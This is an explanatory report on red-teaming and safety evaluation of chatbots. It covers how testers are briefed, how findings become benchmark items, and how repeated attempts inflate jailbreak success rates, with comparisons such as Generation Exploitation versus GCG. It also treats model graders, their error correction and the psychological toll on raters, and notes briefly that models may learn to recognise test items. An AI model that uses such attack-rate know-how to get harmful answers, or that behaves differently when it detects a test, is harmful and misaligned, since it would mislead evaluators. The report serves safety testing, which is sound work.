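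The choice of harm in the brief had a larger effect than most of the wording. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If a red team reports few failures in some area, its brief may be part of the reason. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their instructions or, where the text itself could help an attacker, to describe its main features. This takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the brief turns out to have only a small effect on people. Developers shouldn't drop the definition of harm to get a higher success rate, because testers and raters may then be counting different things.

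Another weakness of open briefs is that testers gather wherever attacks are easy. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this by assigning each tester an area to attack. For every conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five instructions. These specified the rule to break, how hard to push and the kind of use to imitate, and told the tester to choose a topic and commit to it before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group, such as Black women. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way, averaging 16 turns each.

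Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 project and from DEF CON. The STAR conversations were mostly about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended. Many of the DEF CON conversations were about passwords, personal data and the model's training. The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions did not give broader coverage than detailed ones. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the three projects used different models and people for different purposes. DEF CON's visitors also had a board of set challenges, so their task wasn't fully open-ended.

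Random assignment is more clearly useful for analysing the results. Because the program had combined race and gender at random, the researchers could check whether the model failed more often on some combinations than on others. No single race or gender stood out, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Reliable figures for every combination require many more conversations as options are added, because the numbers of options multiply. Six groups of patients and five kinds of question make 30 combinations, so ten conversations for each would take 300.

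A person can keep at most about five instructions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues expect that experts may work less well under such constraints. For the health chatbot, a reasonable compromise would be to assign combinations to the nurse for half her time and let her explore freely for the rest. She would probably have found the fasting problem while exploring freely.

### Recording and grouping the findings

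OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record the prompt and reply, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk level and a note on how they chose that level. The note is easy to skip, but without enough detail an engineer may fix the wrong problem. If the nurse writes only "unsafe Ramadan advice", an engineer may conclude that the chatbot should refuse to discuss Ramadan, which would leave people with diabetes who intend to fast anyway without help. If she writes that the schedule kept a mealtime dose for a meal the patient would skip, the engineer knows what to fix.

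Someone else should then check that the finding is a failure. In STAR, two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their scores were two or more points apart, a third rater read the conversation and both sets of reasons before giving a verdict. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The written reasons showed that some raters read the rules differently. They disagreed about whether a short story containing a stereotype breaks the rule, and about whether an attacker who tricks the model into an offensive answer is to blame for it. A majority vote would have hidden these questions, which whoever writes the marking rule has to settle first.

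STAR also matched raters to the group under attack, so that Black women, for example, judged the attacks on Black women. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Matched raters said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for other raters is 30% in the text and 39% in the table, but even 39% is too low if the table's separate figures for hate speech and stereotypes, both 41%, are correct. The table shows a clear difference between matched and other raters for hate speech (50% against 41%) but little for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Red-teamers who attacked their own group did not succeed significantly more often than outsiders. A developer with a limited budget should therefore prioritise matching raters over matching attackers, at least for hate speech.

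The next step is to group the findings into categories of harm, which determine what the finished test will cover. Anthropic gave the clusters in its 2022 attacks fairly narrow labels, separating theft from identity theft, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) from requests for personal information. Such labels show what testers tried, but they describe topics, and the same fault can appear under several topics. The nurse's finding would lead only to more questions about fasts if it were filed under "religion". Filing it under "insulin and missed meals" would also lead to questions about surgery, night shifts and stomach bugs, where the chatbot may well make the same mistake.

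Each finding also needs a severity level. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of harm. Of those, just 14 give a principled reason for their levels. Severity levels are easier to set for a medical product, since doctors already grade the harm that errors do to patients.

### Writing the items

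A language model can turn the nurse's conversation into a few hundred prompts within minutes by changing the patient's age, insulin, spelling and reason for missing meals. It should also write some similar but harmless prompts, such as a healthy man asking how to stay hydrated during the fast, so that a chatbot can't get full marks by refusing everything.

A person who understands the harm then has to read the results, because a small change can make a dangerous request safe. If a variation changes the patient to one who has type 2 diabetes and doesn't take insulin, the right answer is different. Published tests can include acceptable requests when nobody checks carefully. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large study of jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering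 would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a sign that jailbreaks defeat the policy, but a model that answers an acceptable request hasn't violated it.

Even well-written items lose some of what the red-teamer knew, starting with the context. The nurse might have got her schedule on the sixth message, after the patient had said that his doctor was away and that his family expected him to fast. Without those earlier messages, the chatbot might answer the same question safely. Yet 143 of the 210 benchmarks, or 68%, rely on isolated single-turn interactions. A developer can replay the nurse's first five messages, but they may make no sense if a new version of the chatbot replies differently. A simulated patient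 can respond to what the chatbot writes, but no two runs are quite the same.

A red-team question also loses its surprise once it becomes part of a test. The nurse's question was valuable because nobody at the company had thought of it. Yu and colleagues class 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers. Checking for known faults is a proper use of a benchmark, but a developer would be wrong to treat a good score as evidence about faults that nobody has looked for.

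The tester's explanation is the easiest of the three to save, because the developer can write it into the marking rule. An answer to the fasting question fails if it gives a dose for a meal that the patient will skip. To pass, it has to explain the danger, send him to his diabetes team before Ramadan and describe when he must break the fast. A rater without medical training, or a model grader, can apply that rule. But a new version of the model could leave out the midday dose and make a different mistake, one that the rule doesn't cover but the nurse would spot at once. The developer should keep her original conversation and note with the item so that later readers can tell what the rule was meant to catch.

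### Fixing the number of attempts and the scoring rule

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers usually report the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The rate therefore rises with the number of attempts at each goal.

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

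1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a disguised request for the herbal diet plan works 2% of the time. Ten attempts would then succeed at least once 18% of the time, and fifty attempts about 64% of the time. A developer that reports 2% and a critic who reports 64% may both have correctly measured the same attack on the same chatbot.

Researchers who developed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, while an older method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But they generated only one answer per goal for GCG. For their own method they generated 392, taking eight samples at each of 49 model settings, and scored the most promising one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year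 survival on an old one. The newer jailbreak may still be better, but we can't tell from the published figures.

They also tried a crude attack on the smaller Llama 2 7B. They gave the model each of the 160 requests 50 times, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. The two results came from different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Some of the requests were also harmless, which inflates both figures. Still, anyone who claims that a more elaborate attack works should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

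Two models with the same average failure rate can also have their failures spread differently across prompts. Suppose chatbot A has a 2% chance of failing on each of 100 prompts, while chatbot B always fails on two of them and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both average a 2% failure rate. With 50 attempts per prompt, A fails at least once on about 64% of prompts, while B still fails on 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made Llama 2's outputs more random. The one-try attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

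The number of attempts should come from the threat model. A patient who wants to fast isn't attacking the model and will probably ask once, so the one-try rate describes his risk. Someone determined to get the herbal diet plan may disguise the request in fifty different ways in an evening, so the rate over many tries is more relevant. Publishing both rates, along with the number of tries, takes little effort, and readers can't work out one rate from the other.

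The grader is also part of the scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Scores from the same grader are therefore comparable only after correcting for its errors on each model.

### Running the test and reporting the uncertainty

Developers usually run benchmarks through the API, the connection that other companies' programs use, while most of the public uses a chat page. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) checked whether this difference matters for one model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a general safety test. They asked each question through both the API and the chat page, with web search on and off,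 three times in each setup, and collected 4,812 answers.

On SafetyBench without search, the API answered 88.5% of questions correctly, compared with 85.9% for the chat page. With search on, the API fell to 80.6% and the chat page to 84.4%. Depending on the condition, up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers when the researchers repeated them verbatim. The model refused to answer only four questions, and it refused three of those in just one of three identical runs.

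The audit covers one model, which OpenAI has since superseded, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a conversation about insulin. Much of the inconsistency was also ordinary randomness, since answers from different routes disagreed only 1.14 to 1.30 times as often as repeated answers from the same route. Still, if patients use the health chatbot in an app with search on, it would be careless to test it through the API with search off.

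Yu and colleagues advise recording everything that could change the result, including the exact model version, the date, the settings, any standing instructions and the grader version. "GPT-4" is not specific enough, because a company can change the model it serves under that name.

Then comes the question of what a clean result proves. Suppose the chatbot passes all 300 fasting prompts. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, and to find how far above, one looks for the rate at which 300 straight passes would happen only 5% of the time:

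(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 300 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, or roughly three divided by the number of prompts. If 20,000 patients a year ask similar questions, the chatbot might still give a dangerous answer to 200 of them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

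This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts that a model has generated from a few findings are not. If the 300 prompts are ten variations on each of 30 situations, and the variations mostly pass or fail together, the test provides closer to 30 prompts' worth of evidence than 300, and the upper bound is nearer to 10%.

Small differences between versions deserve the same caution. Suppose the old version failed three of the 300 prompts and the new one failed none. If the two were equally safe, all three failures would still come from the old version about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence of an improvement.

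Anyone who has to rerun the fasting test next year, or judge whether the developer ran it well, would need a record like this invented example.

| Entry | Fasting test |
|---|---|
| Origin | One conversation, with the nurse's note about the midday dose |
| Brief | Open-ended, without examples; full text attached |
| Items | 300 prompts from 30 situations, plus 60 harmless neighbours |
| Expert check | The nurse read all 30 situations and a fifth of the variations |
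| Route | Patients' app, web search on, exact version and date |
| Attempts | One for each prompt; 50 for each of the 30 original wordings |
| Fails if | The answer gives a dose for a meal that the patient will skip |
| Grader | Model, version and wording of its instructions, with its error rate against the nurse |
| Result | No failures in 300 single attempts; upper bound 1% if prompts are independent, about 10% if only situations are |
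| Left out | Children, pregnancy, insulin pumps, all languages except English and Indonesian |

Developers omit the last row most often. They specify which risks aren't covered for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, about a third.

### What the score stands for

A developer can do all this carefully and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, and it is often hard to assess for safety benchmarks because nobody has defined the property being tested. Yu and colleagues found that 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulation or social standard. The rest may still measure something useful, but readers can't tell what the difference between a score of 70 and a score of 80 means for the model's users. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly on pass-or-fail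 rates, which can count a rude joke and advice to take a lethal dose as equal failures. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard their exact counts as indicative.

They suggest linking scores to real use by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, they use refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 84.8% on sexual content, which look fairly similar. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93% sexual content. By the formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 100,000 queries and with a sexual one about nine times in 1,000, some 800 times as often. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own numbers.)

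Weighting by frequency makes sense for a company deciding which safeguard to work on, provided that it weights by severity too. Otherwise the fasting question, which few users ask, would count for almost nothing. Frequency weighting makes less sense for comparing models. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers to 12.5% of the scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimate the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT has far more teenage users. A regulator might care about that harm estimate, but a parent choosing a chatbot should look at the rate of inadequate answers. That rate is uncertain, because the grader used to measure it agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

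Safety scores can also reflect a model's general ability. In 2024 *Safetywashing*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In the fasting test, a stronger model may pass because it reasons better about insulin. That helps patients, but it isn't evidence that the safety training worked, and it may not stop a user who is trying to get the dangerous plan. A weak model can also pass because it can't write a coherent schedule. Including ordinary medical questions alongside the safety items helps separate these cases. If both scores rise together, the developer should be slow to credit its safeguards.

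### Retiring and renewing items

Test items become less useful over time. Every model version may pass them, they may leak into training data or turn out to be defective, or models may learn to recognise them as a test. Changes in medical advice also affect them. If doctors revise their guidance on fasting with an insulin pump, the marking rule for those items will be wrong even if the questions stay the same.

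An item that every version passes no longer helps to compare them, but it can still catch a fault that returns. Ahmad and colleagues describe using such tests to check that a model keeps refusing what it should as it changes. It makes sense to remove these items from the headline score but keep running them. When new items replace them in the score, the developer should run both sets on the same version at least once to tell whether a change in the score came from the chatbot or the questions.

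Yu and colleagues found that 89% of benchmarks evaluate models on fixed, predefined data. Among the exceptions, some draw new material from current news and forums, and others repeat human evaluations every two months. Yu and colleagues also recommend a standing channel for outside red-teamers to submit findings and get credit for them.

New test items require more red-teaming, which an organisation may not welcome. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often happens just before release, when there is little time to act on the results. One of their interviewees said managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Developers should therefore set the date of the next round before they see the results of the current one. For the health chatbot, that could mean paying the nurse to come back a month or two before the next Ramadan. She should test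 the current version without seeing the existing items, and the developer should record how long she takes to find a problem the test would have missed.

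## Replacing raters with model graders

Each new version of the health chatbot gives 1,860 answers in the fasting test: one to each of the 300 prompts and 60 harmless neighbours, and 50 to each of the 30 original wordings. A person who marks one answer a minute needs 31 hours. A model grader that costs a cent per answer does the job for less than $20, and probably much faster. But the grader makes mistakes, and the developer needs people to find out how many and of what kind.

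### What a human label costs

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 of them for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Having people choose the better of two chatbot answers usually costs more than simple labels like these. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a 2026 price of $1 to more than $10 for a person's choice and less than a cent for a model's.

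Specialists cost even more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from practising lawyers. They value the lawyers' time, much of it donated, at about $48,500, or $16 a judgement. Cancer specialists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from how long the work takes. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute to reach a verdict, but about six minutes when they also explained their reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took 419 seconds. Some questions about images in *MM-RLHF* (2025) took more than eight minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which recruits specialists for such work, claims an average rate of $86 an hour. At that rate,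 a 419-second comparison costs $10.

These times understate how long the work takes, because the researchers removed long pauses or unusually slow items to reduce the effect of breaks, many of which employers pay for. Even an eight-hour day without breaks fits only 68 comparisons of 419 seconds each, and the last few are unlikely to get as much attention as the first few. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, how repetitive labelling changes people's preferences is still an open question. A developer can check for fatigue cheaply by repeating a few of the morning's items in the afternoon's batch and counting how many verdicts change.

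Raters also disagree, so one label per answer is often not enough. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call 85% of answers harmful, they will agree on 74.5% by chance alone. Actual agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.41.

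Specialists don't always do better. PhD-level raters in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, reached a kappa of 0.84 when checking reports against written criteria. Professionals doing a similar job in *PRBench* (2025) reached 0.59. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers compared pairs of summaries and agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21.

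### Letting a model choose the better answer in training

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method (2022), a model took over part of the raters' job in preference training, which was to pick the less harmful of two answers. It judges the answers by a list of principles that Anthropic wrote. In the first stage, the model being trained answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, it writes two answers to each request, such as a schedule for coming off insulin and advice to see a doctor. A model picks the answer that fits a principle better, and the developer trains the reward model on these picks. The rest of the procedure is the same as with human labels.

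People still chose which answers were more helpful, but the method replaced their harm labels, which require raters to read the worst material. It also put the developer's choices in writing, where outsiders can dispute them. However, a model may apply a principle in ways its writer did not intend.

A year later, researchers at Google estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that a preference label cost 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person. The estimate left out the cost of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the model. A model trained on both kinds of label did no better than one trained on human labels alone, winning 46% to 48% of comparisons between the two.

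The price gap has grown since then. Banerjee and colleagues spent one to two cents on each model-made example, for both the conversation and the label, and assumed a human one would cost $1.30. They trained three small open models on the data that each budget would buy. At every budget up to $1,000, the model-made data matched or beat the human data, and most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. A developer gets only 769 human examples for $1,000. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, human data overtook the best model-made result for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarising. Mixing the two kinds of data didn't combine their strengths here either.

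The assumed price matters a great deal. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from what Anthropic paid crowdworkers in 2022, but those workers were writing attacks on a model, which takes longer than picking an answer. At the lowest price in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 examples that made human data competitive would cost $1,000. Answer quality may matter too, because the models learned directly from the preferred answers as well as from the choice between answers. One of the human datasets came from Reddit, so some of the advantage may reflect better writing rather than better judgement. Another model also scored the results, and neither task involved harmful content. The study makes a good case for starting with model-made data on a small budget, but a weak one for doing without people on safety.

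Large developers don't disclose how they combine human raters and model graders. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, models now write most of the example answers used in training, while leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *RLTHF* (2025) reduces the cost of human labelling by having a model label everything and people relabel only the small share it most likely got wrong. When people relabelled 6% of the data this way, each human label improved accuracy 16 times as much as relabelling a random example did on one dataset, and five times as much on another.

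### Letting a model mark the answers

In evaluation, the grader gets the user's request, the chatbot's answer and the marking rule, and returns a verdict. A program then counts the verdicts. Longer answers cost more to grade. In *DRBench Pro*, the grader cost 27 cents for each long report, still far less than paying an expert to read it.

Researchers often justify using a model grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *PRBench*, two of the three graders had a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for safety labels, based on only 80 samples.

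That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If two people often disagree, a grader can match their level of agreement and still be wrong a lot. A single grader's biases also affect every answer, whereas when ten raters share the marking, one rater's biases affect only a tenth of the answers.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested note-taking software made by Canvas Medical, where four of them work. Twenty clinicians wrote lists of marking criteria for 823 cases, at about 18 minutes and $29.50 a list, and a model wrote its own lists for two cents each. Early on, the clinicians' lists agreed with each other more than with the model's. In later rounds, they agreed with the model's as much as with each other. But by then the software's median score had risen from 84% to about 95%, so there were smaller differences between notes for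 the lists to agree on. Shah and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to this and partly to better lists from the model. They also checked whether each clinician's list ranked that clinician's favourite note above the worst one, and only 3,060 of 5,797 lists passed. The model's lists didn't have to pass this check.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds graders better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. Unsafe insulin advice is probably also harder to recognise, since it can be polite and fluent but get a single dose wrong. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental-health conversations, a grader agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

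Model graders also have biases. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, describes position bias, where the order of two answers affects the verdict, and self-preference, where a model favours its own output. Banerjee and colleagues dealt with position bias by asking their labelling model about each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and taking the majority verdict. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness agreed with the majority. This shows that the model was consistent, but a consistent grader can still misapply the rule every time. Findeis also let graders run code or search the web, which often, but not always, improved their verdicts.

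Splitting a verdict into small criteria can help with favouritism. The grader in *ProfBench* (2025) scored 15 to 60 criteria for each task, and its totals for three models came within 1.3 points of the human ones. But a long checklist can miss overall quality. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers' rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, but their scores against an expert checklist had a correlation of 0.15. Model graders showed the same pattern. The comparisons also took the lawyers less than half as long as the checklist scoring.

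This is a reason to use comparisons to decide which of two versions of the health chatbot explains diabetes better. The fasting test still needs a rule, because even the better of two answers may contain the dangerous dose.

### What 800 flagged answers mean

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers and a grader flags 800 as unsafe. The grader's sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of safe answers that it passes, is 95%. A developer that reports an unsafe rate of 8% will overstate the true rate, about 3.5%, by more than a factor of two.

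The flagged answers include correct flags and false alarms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation, which for unsafe answers becomes:

flagged share = unsafe rate × sensitivity + (1 − unsafe rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn this round, using a correction that dates from 1978:

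unsafe rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.035

About 353 of the 10,000 answers are therefore unsafe. The grader catches 90% of them, or 318, and misses 35. It also flags 5% of the 9,647 safe answers, or 482. It flags more safe answers than unsafe ones because there are so many more safe answers.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. People judged 3.1% of the answers to harmless prompts to be harmful. Automated graders flagged 352 answers, about 7.8 times as many. The published error rates imply that only about 26 of those flags were correct.

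A grader can also undercount unsafe answers, depending on how common they are as well as on the grader. The grader in the example overcounts when fewer than a third of the answers are unsafe and undercounts above that. Whether a grader's errors make a result conservative therefore depends partly on the unsafe rate. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports false-negative and false-positive rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but both figures are shares of all 270 answers in the check. The other published numbers imply that the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe answers and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, which fits a sample where about 72% of answers were unsafe. On a chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 3.5%, the same grader would flag about 16% of its answers as unsafe.

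*SARSteer* (2025) has a better case for calling its rates upper bounds. Its grader missed three of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe, so it would overcount unsafe answers unless they made up nearly 90% of the total.

Now suppose that people review the grader's work on the 10,000 answers.

| What people read | Answers read | Unsafe answers among them | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
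| Everything | 10,000 | 353 | 3.5% |
| Everything the grader flagged | 800 | 318 | about 40% |
| A random 100 of the flagged answers | 100 | about 40 | about 40% |
| A random 100 flagged and 500 unflagged | 600 | about 42 | about 7% |

Reviewing only the flagged answers cuts the workload by 92%, but people still see 90% of the unsafe answers. The unsafe share of what they read rises from 3.5% to about 40%. If the developer then gives the work to one person instead of a team of twelve, that person sees more than ten times as many unsafe answers as each team member would have seen without screening. People would see fewer unsafe answers if they checked only a sample of the flagged ones.

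A sample is usually enough for a test, where the developer needs an error rate and some examples to learn from. It isn't enough when each flag needs a decision, such as whether to suspend an account. A developer that advertises a 92% cut in human review should therefore also report how many harmful answers its reviewers still read.

### Calibrating a grader

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates used in it are accurate. If the specificity in the example were 93%, the same 800 flags would imply an unsafe rate of 1.2%, compared with 5.7% if it were 97%. The developer needs people to label a sample of answers so that it can estimate both error rates.

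In STAR, Google DeepMind used two raters and brought in a third when they disagreed. This works here too if the first two see neither each other's verdicts nor the grader's, as in *DRBench Pro*. The unsafe examples shouldn't all be answers that the grader flagged, because its sensitivity would then look perfect. Some can come from human red-teamers' findings, provided that these resemble the failures the test is meant to catch.

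In the example, the number of safe answers in the sample matters most. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about five percentage points either side of 3.5%, which is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 safe answers and the same 100 unsafe ones, the margin falls to about 1.7 points, while adding unsafe answers hardly narrows it. Their rule for dividing a fixed budget suggests about eight safe answers for each unsafe one here, which also means labellers read fewer unsafe answers than they would with an even split.

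Some developers may not need the grader. If people read 1,100 random answers instead, the margin would be about 1.1 points, and they would see about 39 unsafe answers rather than 100. For a single estimate of a rare harm, this is more accurate than using the grader with the same amount of human labelling. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None beat human-only evaluation on the same labelling budget, although one did on an easier benchmark. A grader is more useful when one calibration serves many versions of a chatbot, or when the developer wants to find the failures as well as count them.

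A grader's average sensitivity can hide poor performance in one language. If one unsafe answer in nine is in Indonesian, a grader that catches 95% of unsafe answers in English and 50% in Indonesian has an overall sensitivity of 90%. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement separately for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with kappas of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.81 on a safe/unsafe choice. Developers should do the same for each language and each kind of harm they claim to cover, since multilingual failures are fairly common in chatbots themselves. They can save some labelling by choosing items carefully, which is the subject of *Metric Match*, but five labelled answers are too few to check a grader in any language.

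The grader needs to be recalibrated when its model or the wording of its instructions changes, or when the chatbot changes substantially. The correction still works if unsafe answers become rarer, but it assumes that the grader is as good at recognising them as before. A new chatbot version might put the midday insulin dose in a table at the end instead of in the text, where the grader used to find it. People should therefore read some unflagged answers from each release. Even if they find no unsafe answers in a sample of 300 out of 9,200, the grader could still have missed about 90, so this check can detect large changes but can't replace calibration.

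### Where people are still needed

Model graders do best when someone has already decided what a good answer is. With the fasting rule, the nurse has decided that a dose for a skipped meal is a failure, so the model only has to look for one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and gives the expense of such work as the reason for automating it. Model-written criteria may be good enough for routine cases. Where a mistake could kill someone, an expert should write or at least read the criteria, and should label the calibration sample.

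Judgments about contested values are harder to delegate to a model grader. The correction formula assumes that each answer has a true label, and Lee and colleagues say they assume people agree or have a procedure for resolving disagreements. If Muslim patients and hospital doctors disagree about how firmly the chatbot should discourage fasting, averaging their verdicts doesn't make either group wrong. A grader that returns one verdict will hide the disagreement. The developer should therefore collect labels from both groups, publish the split and take responsibility for the rule it chooses.

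People also have to notice when the setting has changed. A model grader can apply a rule about insulin and meals to thousands of answers without detecting that patients in a particular town can't get the glucose tablets every answer recommends. Using a second model to check the first may not help if both were trained on similar text. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that layers of model-based evaluation can add uncertainty unless they are checked against human judgements or results on real tasks.

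Several researchers now want to combine people and models in a single judging system. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, plans to build one that might ask a person when the model is unsure. It also plans a leaderboard to compare this system with models and people working alone. The founders argue that people and models make different mistakes, so a person may catch what a second model would miss. One of them worked on a 2024 DeepMind study in which people and models together found more vulnerabilities than models alone, though the advantage was modest. The founders accept that models may eventually be the best judges.

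Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks. Regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and she wants AI evaluations to be as specific. A judge that ranks first on a general leaderboard could still be poor at marking insulin advice. The leaderboard also needs correct answers to score judges against, and people will find it difficult to agree on these for subjects such as cultural bias or companionship with chatbots.

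Another weakness of calling in a person only when the grader's confidence is low is that nobody sees its high-confidence mistakes. All 35 unsafe answers that the grader missed in the example could be mistakes of this kind. A combined system therefore needs to send people some random answers as well as the doubtful ones. The random answers would also give them a break from difficult cases.

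## Protecting testers and raters from psychological harm

Some of the health chatbot's users will tell it that they want to die, so the developer has to test how it answers them. A rater reads the test conversations and judges the replies, and a red-teamer writes the user's messages. She plays a suicidal patient in one conversation and a man who wants to push his ex-wife towards suicide in the next. If she does her job well, the chatbot sometimes helps the man. She then copies its answer into a report, records how harmful it is and starts on the next attack.

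Testers and raters both need protection, though probably of different kinds. Most of the evidence on how such work affects people comes from content moderators, who review material on online platforms for rule violations. Researchers have borrowed many of the proposed remedies from actors, therapists and war photographers.

### Reading the material and producing it

Raters are at risk because they are exposed to disturbing material. People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) have unwanted memories of a traumatic event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Since 2013 the American manual of mental disorders has counted repeated or extreme exposure to disturbing details as a possible cause, but exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of someone's job. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) attribute this effect to learning fear by watching others, much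 as someone who sees a crash on television may start to avoid that junction. Watching generally does less lasting damage than being in danger, and only a small minority of people develop PTSD after a traumatic event. But a moderator may look at hundreds or thousands of items a day. The manual's examples, such as police officers who keep hearing details of child abuse, concern real events, so it is less clear how the definition applies to a scene generated by a model.

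Like raters, red-teamers read harmful material, but they also help create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactional labour. Red-teamers imagine the harm a malicious user might do, get the model to produce it, document the result and repeat the process. The paper links this work to moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. A red-teamer may wonder what sort of person is so good at writing malicious messages to an ex-wife, even though she knows the ex-wife is fictional.

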